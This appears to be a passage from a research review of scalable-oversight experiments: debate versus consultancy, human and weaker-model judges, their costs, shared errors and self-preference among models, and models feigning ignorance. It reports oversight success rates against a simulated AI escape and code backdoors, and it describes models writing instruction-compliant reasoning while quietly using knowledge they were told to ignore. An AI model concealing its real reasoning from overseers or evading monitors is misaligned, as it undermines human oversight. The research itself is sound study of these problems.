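Experimenters also test whether people are able and willing to do the work. For the one-turn debates, Parrish and colleagues gave 400 people a reading test, which 249 passed, and 194 of those went on to judge. About one task in ten was a catch trial, which anyone paying attention could answer. In some catch trials, the wrong answer came with an argument from a different question. The 6.2% of judges who got fewer than 60% of the catch trials right lost access to the work. For the two-turn debates, Parrish and colleagues hired 32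 of 144 applicants and kept the best 16 after a pilot. Those 16 were probably better readers than most people an employer would find without such tests.

Michael and colleagues paid judges by the hour but ranked them by a score:

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and t is the number of extra rounds the judge requested. A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1. Ignoring the penalty for extra rounds, a judge who gives the correct answer 90% scores −0.15, and one who gives it 10% scores −3.32. Because confident mistakes lower the score so much, judges get the best average score by reporting what they really believe. The average was −0.89 in debates between people, and between −1.16 and −1.24 in consultancies with people, debates with GPT-4 and consultancies with GPT-4. In those last three settings, judges were right at least 74% of the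 time but would have scored better on average by stopping immediately at 50%. Accuracy does not measure how many extra rounds they requested or how confident they were when they were wrong.

Human judges care about things other than money. Several judges in the two-turn experiment said they avoided abstaining because they didn't like to appear indecisive, and the researchers had to reassure them that they would not lose the job for abstaining often. Recchia and colleagues recruited participants in two waves and offered only the second a bonus of $15 for each correct answer. In the first wave, people with GPT-4's lists did slightly worse than those without (72% against 74%), and in the second they did slightly better (75% against 74%). The bonus may have made people more careful, but the instructions changed at the same time and the second wave was smaller.

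Participants may also drop out or get help. Recchia and colleagues planned for 70 people in the first wave, but only 67 finished, so they recruited extra people for the second wave. The rules allowed substitutes, and at least one participant passed the work on to someone else. In the preliminary experiment, one person admitted to asking an outside source.

Chatbots have made it much easier for judges to get help secretly. If a judge asks a chatbot for the answer, the experiment partly measures the chatbot's accuracy. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues banned chatbots and had participants record their screens while they did their research, but a recording of one screen does not show what a person does on a phone. In the preliminary experiment, they included a puzzle about pushing blocks around a grid to distinguish people from AI. They had designed it to be too hard for GPT-4,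 but such a puzzle works only until models can solve it.

### What a verdict costs

The table compares what researchers reported about judges' time and pay.

| Experiment | Judges | Time | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 194 from Mechanical Turk | Up to 90 seconds with the story | $0.15 per question, plus $0.40 if correct |
| Bowman and colleagues | 10 from the data-labelling company Surge AI | Up to 5 minutes per story question | At least $20 an hour |
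| Michael and colleagues | 19 employees of New York University | 2.7 to 4.2 rounds on average | Hourly |
| Recchia and colleagues, preliminary | 192 from Prolific | About 7 minutes per question | £18.16 for four questions and further tests |
| Recchia and colleagues, main | 106 freelancers from Upwork | About 20 minutes of research per question | $17.50 per question, plus bonuses |

A verdict thus cost about 40 cents in the one-turn experiment and more than 40 times as much in the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues. That experiment compared only two versions of one simple protocol, using 5,088 final verdicts from 106 participants. At the reported rates, the verdicts cost about $90,000 in basic pay and roughly $20,000 in bonuses for correct answers. If participants used the full 20 minutes on each verdict, their research took about 1,700 hours.

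Experimenters also pay for time that produces no verdicts. In the preliminary experiment, the median participant spent 18 minutes on the instructions, 29 on the four questions and 18 on tests of reasoning afterwards. Human debaters must be paid too. For the one-turn debates, writers earned about $25 per story, including bonuses, for around 14 arguments. The two arguments for one question therefore cost about $3.60, nearly three times as much as three judges' verdicts on it. Using models as debaters removes this cost, but experimenters still have to pay the judges.

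These experiments also take time to design and organise. Michael and colleagues took nearly a year to get from their first pilots to their final results. They developed the consultancy comparison in June 2023, four months after they began collecting debates, and added GPT-4 as a debater in July. The group of participants changed over those months, so the judges differed slightly across the four settings. After accounting for this, they found that the difference between human debate and human consultancy was still significant, but barely.

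### Which non-experts?

The people in these experiments all lacked knowledge of the subject but otherwise varied widely. Michael and colleagues' participants included 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team and six members of the research team. They took turns as debaters and judges, so they knew from experience how to defend a wrong answer. They also found out the correct answer after each debate and met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong. They learned, for example, to ask a consultant to expand particular quotations, or even to quote random passages, in case these contained the missing evidence.

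Parrish and colleagues' judges on Mechanical Turk had no such training, although they too learned after each question whether they had been right. When hiring for the two-turn debates, the researchers preferred teachers, writers and lawyers, whose work seemed closer to judging arguments, to programmers and doctors. The five judges in the code debates knew nothing about programming, and they searched badly even though they had already judged for Khan and colleagues. A reader of *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* doubted that they were typical of future overseers, and pointed out that a judge could ask both debaters what to search for. A journalist or lawyer might think of this without prompting.

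Judges with similar backgrounds can differ widely too. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the two best judges were right in all 36 of the debates between people that they judged, while the average across judges was 84%. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, ten people worked without AI. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment, and two others scored 50% and 58%. These differences are much larger than the ten-percentage-point difference between debate and consultancy in Michael and colleagues' experiment.

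It is hard to predict who will judge well. Experience in medicine, law or invented languages made no significant difference in the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues. In their preliminary experiment, people who were better with numbers were slightly more accurate, but the link was weak.

None of these experiments gave the same debates to crowd workers, trained annotators and professionals from other fields, so they can't show how much of the variation in results comes from the choice of judges. University debaters scored 84%, but we can't infer from that what workers on Mechanical Turk would score on the same transcripts. A model judge that gives the same verdicts as one of these groups may therefore disagree with another.

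## What happens when a weaker model is the judge?

The simplest substitute for a non-expert human judge is a model that is smaller or older than the debater. The experimenter measures the gap between the two models by giving them the same questions without help and taking the difference between their scores. The weaker model then judges the stronger one's arguments. In an experiment by Elasky and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 60.5% of a set of grid puzzles alone and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 28.8%, so Opus 4.5 played the role of an overseer assessing work that is usually beyond it.

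### The first broad test

Kenton and colleagues drew 128 questions from each of nine datasets and turned each into a choice between a right and a wrong answer. In three of the datasets, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In five others, which included school mathematics, logic and difficult science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The ninth added images, which the debaters and the judge could all see. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

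Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Compared with judging alone, debate clearly helped three of the four judges when the article was hidden, although all of them did better still when they could read the article themselves. On text questions where nothing was hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5, did not significantly improve Gemini 1.0 Pro's results, and made Gemini 1.5 Pro's worse. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, gained nothing from debate when the article was hidden and did better alone when nothing was hidden.

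Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the debates, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. That leaves two judges that were weaker than the debaters by a suitable amount, and debate helped them little or not at all when they had the same information as the debaters.

Changes to the set-up made little difference. Judges did about as well after one round of debate as after three. Asking them to reason in writing before the verdict either had no significant effect or made them less accurate. This may be because a weak judge that works through the problem itself then disregards better reasoning from the debaters.

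Kenton and colleagues listed the lack of human judges as a limitation. They also suspected that models are badly prepared to judge debates, since developers mostly fine-tune and test them on answering questions directly. If so, the unfamiliar format explains part of the disappointing result, and a little training in judging might improve it.

### When an accurate judge provides no oversight

Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy, in which Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for the answer it preferred. The model chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden article and 84% of the text questions without one. Judges found it about equally convincing when it chose correctly and when it didn't. In open debate, where an opponent had to attack the chosen answer, judges did slightly worse when the choice was right but much better when it was wrong.

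A judge who believes everything can therefore be very accurate, as long as the system is usually right. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for this reason. Their benchmark instead scores how much a protocol rewards a system for telling the truth:

agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

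p(true) is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after the system has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after the system has argued for it. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. A judge who believes everything assigns both answers a probability of 1, so the difference is zero however accurate the verdicts are.

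When two copies of one model debate, writing at the same time, the judge reads the same transcript whichever copy the experimenter is scoring. The two probabilities therefore add up to 1, and the measure is equivalent to scoring the judge's confidence in the right answer. The two measures differ for consultancy, the protocol that most experiments compare with debate.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the benchmark on 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They gave some of the stronger models a calculator that the judge lacked. Debate scored highest, while consultancy scored lower than both the judge's unaided opinion and a single argument that the judge could not question. They concluded that talking to the consultant had made the judge easier to manipulate. The human participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, credited their success to questioning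 the model. A substitute judge may lack that skill, but one small model tested on 100 easy problems can't establish a general difference between models and people.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues investigated why debate helps some weaker judges and not others. In their version, a proposer writes a solution and defends it. A critic, another copy of the same model, says whether it agrees and why. The judge sees the whole problem and decides whether the solution is right. They compared this form of debate with open consultancy on 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

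They scored the judges by macro-F1 rather than accuracy, because a judge can get a respectable accuracy by always giving the same verdict. If 62.5% of the solutions are right, a judge who approves everything is 62.5% accurate. Macro-F1 averages two scores, one for how well the judge identifies right solutions and one for how well it identifies wrong ones. The judge who approves everything scores about 77% on right solutions and 0% on wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is about 38%.

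The table shows how each model did alone, how many points of macro-F1 the critic added, and how often the judge had done some checking of its own when it reached a correct verdict.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Solved alone (stronger / judge) | Gain from critic | Judge checked (without / with critic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 | 99% / 98% |
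| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% / 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% / 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% / 53% |

The last two gains were not significant. The gap in solo scores does not explain why the critic helped with the two larger Qwen models but not with the gpt-oss models, because the gaps were similar, at 8.5 and 8.7 points respectively.

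In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal propose two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says instead of just summarising it. Both conditions held for the three pairs that improved and failed for the other two. They give an example of each outcome.

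One problem is to find a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*. A node's subtree consists of the node and everything below it. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, reached when every other node is directly below the root, because the root's subtree then has size *n* and each of the others has size 1. The proposer's program rejected only totals smaller than *n*. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and a trivial case, and approved the program. The critic pointed out the correct minimum and gave the failing case *n* = 3, *s* = 3, where the smallest possible total is 5. The judge worked through this small claim, which did not require solving the problem, and changed its verdict.

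In the other example, a program gave the right result for every input except zero, and the critic pointed this out. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote out a table of checks in which the program had a special rule for zero, which it did not, and then confidently rejected the critic's objection.

Where the critic helped, it mainly reduced the share of wrong solutions that judges approved, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before. If developers use the verdicts as rewards, approving a wrong solution trains a model to produce more like it.

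The critic's opening message accounted for nearly all of the debate's effect on the verdict. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rebuttals, judges in the three successful pairs gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues' finding about the number of rounds is consistent with this. But the theoretical case for debate depends on long exchanges, and some of Michael and colleagues' human judges reached the wrong verdict after stopping at one round. Later rounds may matter more to people, who may need a misunderstanding cleared up, or they may matter only for harder questions.

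These results call for caution. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, because consultancy then worked better. There were only five pairs, and the three successful ones were also the most capable, so general ability might explain why they succeeded. In those pairs, judges who saw the critic's message scored within three points of the critic, so a judge who simply agreed with the critic would have done about as well. The critic was free to say what it believed, so the experiment doesn't show how these judges would handle a critic trying to mislead them.

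### How far behind can the judge be?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the gap affects oversight across 14 models. As a measure of general ability, they used each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. These are Elo ratings, as in chess. They also gave each model separate Elo ratings for how well it played the overseer and the overseen system in four games. If these ratings are E(overseer) and E(overseen), the overseer's chance of winning is

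p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E(overseen) − E(overseer)) / 400))

Two equally rated players each win half the time, and an overseer rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

In debate, the judge is the overseer. On three of the four sets of questions, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at beating the judge. On the fourth, ability made little difference in either role. Engels and colleagues consider the main pattern promising because it suggests a good judge can stay effective against very persuasive debaters. It also means results depend heavily on the judge, which is the part researchers replace when they use a model instead of a person.

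"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 Elo points more capable than the overseer, if trusted models of intermediate ability could bridge the gap in steps. The estimate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding backdoors in code, and 9.4% for a simulated attempt by an AI to escape. Debate's higher figure is about what a judge would get by tossing a coin. The estimates extend the fitted lines beyond the data, since the most and least capable models were only 274 points apart. Each set of debate questions contained just 20.

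### A weak model is not a layperson

A layperson judging a specialist question often reasons well but lacks a necessary fact. A small language model has read a vast amount of text, including obscure facts that a layperson wouldn't know, but it may be unable to follow an argument through several steps.

In an experiment by Carro and colleagues on little-known scientific developments, people became more accurate after the debate, while the small open model Gemma-3-4B became less accurate. Gemma chose the right statement 72.3% of the time before the debate and 47.5% afterwards, which is about chance level. A researcher who had tested only Gemma would have concluded that debate makes judges less accurate.

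The comparison is imperfect because about half of the people began with a false general belief, while the researchers gave Gemma none. Gemma's fall could come from weak reasoning or, as Kenton and colleagues suspected of their own judges, from the unfamiliar task of judging a debate, but in either case Gemma does not behave like a person who doesn't know the answer.

Among stronger models without an implanted belief, debate significantly helped only GPT-5.2, which rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters but not much weaker. But they did not vary this gap directly, and debate helped people even though the gap was presumably largest for them. A single scale of ability can't easily explain the results for both people and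 Gemma.

Questions that are too hard for a small model to answer from memory can also be too hard for it to reason about. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B judged 620 expert-level questions on which two stronger models disagreed and one of them was right. The judges scored 19.6% when they worked alone and had to choose from all the options. With debate they scored 49.2%, about what they would have got by picking one of the two debaters' answers at random. They scored 57.0% when they read arguments that the two models had written without any exchange.

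The judges scored 62.1% under the researchers' preferred protocol, in which the two stronger models try to settle their disagreement together. This score shows little about the judges, because the stronger models reached agreement at least 96% of the time and GPT-4o-mini accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. A judge who always followed the better of the two models would have scored 64.6%.

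Model judges also have weaknesses unrelated to ignorance. Kenton and colleagues found that their judges often favoured an answer because of its position, and did so more in debate than under other protocols. Experimenters can cancel this bias on average by randomising the order of the answers, but individual verdicts still depend on that order.

### Shared errors and family preference

A weak judge may also make the same mistakes as the strong model it oversees. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. With 71 models and four-option questions, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong options at random. With a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same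 company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies.

Newer results suggest that models still tend to share wrong answers, though some of this agreement may only mean that certain wrong answers are tempting to people as well as models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a small comparison on 46 science questions, in which GPT-4.1 and the Claude models were often highly confident in the wrong answers they shared. All four models were wrong on six questions.

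An invented example shows how shared mistakes can affect oversight experiments. A consultant gets 20 out of 100 four-option questions wrong, and a model judge answering alone gets 40 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, the judge will favour the consultant's wrong answer on about three of the 20 questions (20 × 0.4 × ⅓) before hearing any argument. If the judge gets all 20 wrong and chooses the same wrong option as the consultant 60% of the time, it will favour the consultant's answer on 12. A layperson who guesses will pick it on about five. The model judge will then seem more gullible than a person, although it reached those wrong answers on its own.

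Kim and colleagues' measure leaves out questions that only one of the models gets wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) includes them. It takes all pairs of answers in which at least one model is wrong and calculates the share in which both are wrong in the same way. This would give an experimenter a better idea of how often a particular judge is likely to share a debater's mistake.

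Judges also favour models that resemble them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

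To test whether this was a general pattern, Goel and colleagues needed a measure of similarity that did not depend on accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions just because both are right. They therefore calculated

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two unrelated models with the same accuracies. A similarity of 0 means that two models agree no more than unrelated ones would. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers had accounted for the marked models' accuracy. The effect was generally larger for small judges, which are the kind that oversight experiments use. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

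Kenton and colleagues may have seen a similar preference. Their Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 as a less persuasive debater than its general ability would suggest, and the researchers speculated that the judges preferred arguments from Gemini models. In all five of Elasky and colleagues' pairs, the judge and the model it judged came from the same developer.

A judge model's preference for the debaters' style could distort comparisons between protocols. When both debaters are copies of one model, the preference favours neither of them. In consultancy, it makes the judge more likely to believe the only speaker, right or wrong. Debate may then look better than it would with a judge who has no such preference. None of these experiments measured the size of this effect, but an experimenter could do so by repeating the comparison with a judge of similar ability from another developer. The new judge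 would still share some errors with the debaters, as models from different developers do.

Adding more judges does not remove errors they share. When Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of small groups of people by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Groups of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, each instructed to hold either a true or a false belief, showed no significant improvement, and groups of seven did no better than groups of three. Discussion after the debate did raise accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in groups of seven that mixed different models. The judges in these groups also had different invented backgrounds, so the mix of models may not be the reason.

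### When small models know more than laypeople

The case for using a weaker model as the judge depends on having questions it can't answer alone, and these are getting harder to find. Gemma-3-4B is very small by current standards, yet it had far more knowledge of the ten topics in Carro and colleagues' study than the people did. Gemini 3 Flash scored 92.9% before the debate.

A judge that starts with such high accuracy has little room to improve. Debate raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy to 96.0%, removing about 43% of its errors, compared with only about 28% of the errors people made. Yet the improvement was statistically significant for people and not for the model, because so few of the model's verdicts could change. The questions a knowledgeable model still gets wrong are also unlikely to be typical. For some, its training data may have contained a common mistake, which the debaters may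 share.

Hiding a text from the judge still reduces a capable model's accuracy to chance, but debaters can often supply the missing information by quoting the text.

Experimenters can also keep using old models. An old model has a low unaided baseline, but it may be unable to use a debate, as Gemma 7B was. Old models also become unavailable, so later researchers may not be able to repeat an experiment with the same judge. Engels and colleagues, for example, had to leave Gemini Pro out of their debate experiments because the service they used no longer offered it.

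The remaining option is to use harder questions. Elasky and colleagues chose competitive programming and grid puzzles after finding that most other suitable tests were too easy for current models or had unreliable answer keys. A weaker model can still be a useful judge on such questions, as it was in three of their five pairs. But few laypeople could follow an argument about a competition program, so researchers would struggle to run the same debates with human non-experts and compare the verdicts.

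## Can a strong model judge as if it did not know the answer?

If a strong model could set aside what it knows, researchers would not need to keep finding harder questions. They could choose questions that laypeople can follow and tell the model to judge them as a layperson would, which would give them a judge that reasons well but knows little. This approach, called feigned ignorance, requires only a sentence in the judge's instructions.

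Suppose two debaters argue about whether Mercury or Venus takes longer to turn once on its axis. Debater A picks Mercury, arguing that the Sun's gravity has slowed the spin of the planet closest to it. Debater B picks Venus and cites radar measurements. Debater B is right: Venus takes about 243 days and Mercury about 59. The judge is a strong language model that learned this in training, but the experimenter tells it to decide as someone who has never studied astronomy would.

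That instruction has three parts. The judge must not state the fact, for example by mentioning 243 days before debater B has given a figure. It must not use the fact by letting it make debater B's case look stronger. It must also behave as a person who didn't know the fact would. A judge that tossed a coin would meet the first two requirements but not the third, because laypeople might find the point about the Sun's gravity convincing and mostly choose Mercury. An experimenter can tell whether the judge stated the fact by reading its answer. Finding out whether the judge used it requires a comparison, either with a judge that doesn't know the fact or with a question for which the judge lacks the relevant fact.

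No published experiment seems to have measured how well debate judges can feign ignorance when told to. The evidence comes from forecasting, surveys, role-play and games, so any conclusion about debate is an inference.

### Forecasting events that a model remembers

Forecasting researchers would like to test models on past events because they can score the answers at once. A model may have read about the outcomes in training, so some researchers tell it to use only what was known before a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The outcomes of 201 questions came before every model's training data ended, so the models had probably read about them. The other 276 outcomes came later, so no model could know them. The instructions allowed only knowledge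 from before 2023. A model that obeyed should have done about equally well on both sets.

Li and colleagues used the Brier score:

B = (p − y)²

Here p is the probability the model gives to "yes", and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A model that gives an event a 90% probability scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A model that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

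Without the instruction to feign ignorance, the models did much better on questions whose outcomes they had probably read about than on those whose outcomes they did not know. The instruction closed only 48% of this gap overall. It closed 91% on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suspect that models have more trouble suppressing what they know about heavily covered events, such as elections. If so, feigning ignorance would work worst on well-known facts.

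The models used what they knew about events after the cutoff, but they almost always followed the instruction not to mention it. On questions whose outcomes they had probably read about, between 98% and 99% of their written reasoning contained no reference to anything after the cutoff. GPT-4o checked the reasoning, and people who reviewed a sample of 36 answers agreed with it 94% of the time.

One question was whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by the start of 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro took 10% to 20% as a rough starting point, based on past wars, and then answered 4%. There was no ceasefire. A careful forecaster might also have gone as low as 4%, so this answer alone can't show whether the model used its knowledge of the outcome. The leak of that knowledge shows only in the scores over many questions.

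When the models reasoned in writing, the remaining gap was larger for the three reasoning models (0.097) than for the other six (0.067), although the reasoning models' text was slightly cleaner. Li and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that training rewards these models both for text that follows instructions and for right answers, so they learn to write compliant reasoning that leads to the answer they remember.

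To check whether the later questions were simply harder, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions, all settled in the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data ran to about the end of that year, while GPT-5.1's stopped in September. When told to ignore later knowledge, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions whose answers neither model could know, GPT-5.1 was slightly better (0.21 against 0.23), so greater general skill does not explain DeepSeek's advantage. This is only one pair of models, but people found the earlier and later questions about equally hard. Metaculus users' early predictions scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one.

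### Facts that matter only indirectly

Telling a model to ignore a fact works better when the question is about that fact than when the fact only affects the answer indirectly. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told models to act as if their knowledge ended at a certain date and counted how often this changed their answers. The instruction changed the answers to about 82.5% of questions about events and 70% of questions about words whose meaning had changed, but only 19.2% of questions about something that a later event had affected. For example, a model told that its knowledge ends in 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will be held in 2020, but the models tended to answer 2021, the year to which the pandemic delayed the Games.

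A debate judge has to ignore both the answer and the facts that the arguments depend on. For the question about Venus, those facts include whether radar can measure a planet's spin. An instruction to ignore the answer does not mention them.

Reasoning models did much better in this experiment. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on at least 70% of the questions about indirect effects, while DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length, did so on at most 15%. This need not contradict Li and colleagues' result, because the two tests measure different things. A model passes the Olympics test by working out what would have happened without the pandemic, which takes reasoning. The Brier score is also affected by small shifts in probability, which reasoning may not remove.

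The way a model reasons also matters. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a stricter measure, counting only answers that were correct for the cutoff date. When they asked GPT-4o to think step by step, its success on indirect questions fell from 50.5% to 25.1%. They suspect that the extra steps brought later events to mind. Success rose to 66.4% when the model first restated its cutoff and then recalled relevant facts with their dates. With the best prompt for each model, the three models they tested scored between 59% and 71%.

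Llama-3.3-70B leaked later knowledge even when asked direct questions. Asai and colleagues told it to assume a knowledge cutoff between zero and nine years before certain historical events, then asked whether each event had ever occurred. It correctly answered "no" 72% of the time with the basic instruction and 89.5% with both recall steps. Better prompts can therefore reduce leakage, but a fair amount remains.

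### What a persona claims and how it rates

Survey researchers sometimes have a model play people with different backgrounds. Opinions have no right answers, so accuracy can't show whether the model is using knowledge the persona lacks. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore paired each real item with an invented one. For example, they paired psyllium husk, a food supplement, with "Psyllyer humb". They discarded every invented name that any of the tested models claimed to recognise. A persona that has heard of neither item should rate the two about equally.

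The instructions said that the persona had never heard of the item. In one test, two models each answered 96 questions about whether they knew real items, and neither ever claimed to know one. In a separate test with the same kind of instruction, five models rated items from 1 to 7. They rated real items with a favourable record 0.32 points higher than their invented twins. The difference appeared in all five models and for 72 of the 88 favourable items.

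For items with an unfavourable record, the average difference was close to zero, but there were opposite effects in two groups. Real household chemicals and food additives scored 0.36 points below their twins on fairly direct questions about their hazards. Real brands and civic organisations scored 0.44 points above theirs on less direct questions, such as how likely the persona was to buy from the company. Lee and colleagues chose these groups after seeing the results, so the pattern needs a new test.

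The 0.32-point leak was small compared with the gap for expert personas, which were free to use their knowledge and rated favourable items at least 2.8 points above unfavourable ones. Real names may also sound more natural than invented ones, and a person who had never heard of psyllium husk might prefer it for that reason. Lee and colleagues had no human participants, so they could not tell how much of the leak came from knowledge.

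If debate judges have a similar preference, they will favour a debater who cites a real study over one who invents a study, even when a layperson could not tell the difference. Debate would then seem to protect laypeople from fabricated evidence better than it does.

### Knowledge in the prompt and knowledge in the weights

Forecasts and survey ratings draw on what a model learned in training. A model may also have to ignore something in its prompt. Zhang (2026) studied this in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, using 480 scenes from games and simulations. In one, a character who knows no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse, and a companion asks what they said. The model playing the character can read the Spanish but should not reveal what it means.

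Each scene had a twin with a different hidden fact. Zhang subtracted the share of replies that named the twin's fact from the share that named the scene's own fact, which cancels out guessing. Across 11 open-weight models, the difference was 67 percentage points for speech in a language the character did not know and 72 points for speech the character could not hear. Most models answered correctly when asked what the character could perceive. In the scenes where they were right about the unknown language, the difference was still 68 points, so they failed even the requirement not to state the fact.

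Five of the six proprietary models rarely leaked, staying at or below 9 points in the main conditions. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5.5, which leaked 26 points on speech in an unknown language when it reasoned little, and 3 points when it reasoned more.

A model that ignored the unheard speech in one format could still leak it in another. Gemma-4-31B's leakage rose from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene. Changing only the character description raised Qwen3.8-27B's leakage from 9 to 68 points, and several changes together raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0 to 21. Experimenters should therefore recheck a judge whenever they rewrite its instructions.

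The most reliable remedy was to give the model only what the character could observe. This lowered the average leak from 61 points to zero, and the models could still report what the character was allowed to know. It works because a program can find the fact in the prompt and delete it, but editing the prompt can't remove a fact stored in the model's weights, such as the rotation of Venus.

Instructions can mark what is off limits more clearly for knowledge in the prompt than for knowledge in the weights. Zhang's scenes stated who could hear or understand each remark. Knowledge in the weights has no such labels, and Gao and colleagues suggest that cutoffs may fail partly because some training texts have no dates. So even if a proprietary model keeps a secret given in its prompt, what it learned in training may still affect its verdict.

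In debates about a hidden story, the experimenter keeps the story out of the judge's prompt, so the judge doesn't need to pretend not to know the answer unless the story was in its training data. Michael and colleagues suggest training a model judge on human verdicts instead of correct answers so that it relies more on the debate, but they are not sure this would be enough.

### How well people pretend not to know

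People are better than one might expect at acting as if they did not know an answer, but they still make mistakes. In *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, Mazor, Firestone and Phillips (2026) had 1,001 adults play online versions of Battleship or Hangman. In half of the main games, players saw the solution from the start and had to play as if they had not. They could earn a bonus for playing like people without hints.

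In Battleship, people pretending not to know the answer needed about as many guesses as they did in real games (15.8 against 16.1). In Hangman, they made more wrong guesses on words that real players found harder, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Other participants who watched replays could not tell pretence from real play. They were right 51% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. A simple statistical classifier did better, at 72% on Battleship and 60% on Hangman.

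Some players overacted when pretending not to know the answer. In Hangman, pretenders made 2.80 wrong guesses per game, compared with 1.94 in real games. They also misjudged what would occur to someone who did not know the word. When real players were asked to complete the fruit "_A_A_A", 90% guessed B or N, as in "banana". Among pretenders, 78% did so if they knew the word was "banana", but only 29% did if they knew it was "papaya".

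Mazor and colleagues conclude that pretenders mostly act out a simplified picture of their own thinking. This would also explain why pretended games varied too little. The number of misses per Battleship game had a standard deviation of 1.61 in pretended games and 2.60 in real ones. A model that plays many laypeople might likewise play the same typical layperson each time, so that its verdicts vary too little.

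These results are also a reason not to use human experts who promise to ignore what they know. Such experts may seem convincing to observers, but can still make different choices from people who don't know the answer.

### What leakage would do to a debate experiment

Debate researchers already give judges instructions about what they are supposed to know. Kenton and colleagues told their judges that they had not read the article, which was true in the sense that the experiment did not give them a copy. On questions without an article, they asked judges to decide on the evidence presented but did not tell them to ignore their own knowledge. The judge's instructions in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) do forbid outside knowledge. Such instructions may not be enough. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that a judge's prior beliefs play a significant role in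 its evaluations in subjective domains, even when its instructions tell it to assess predefined qualities of the arguments.

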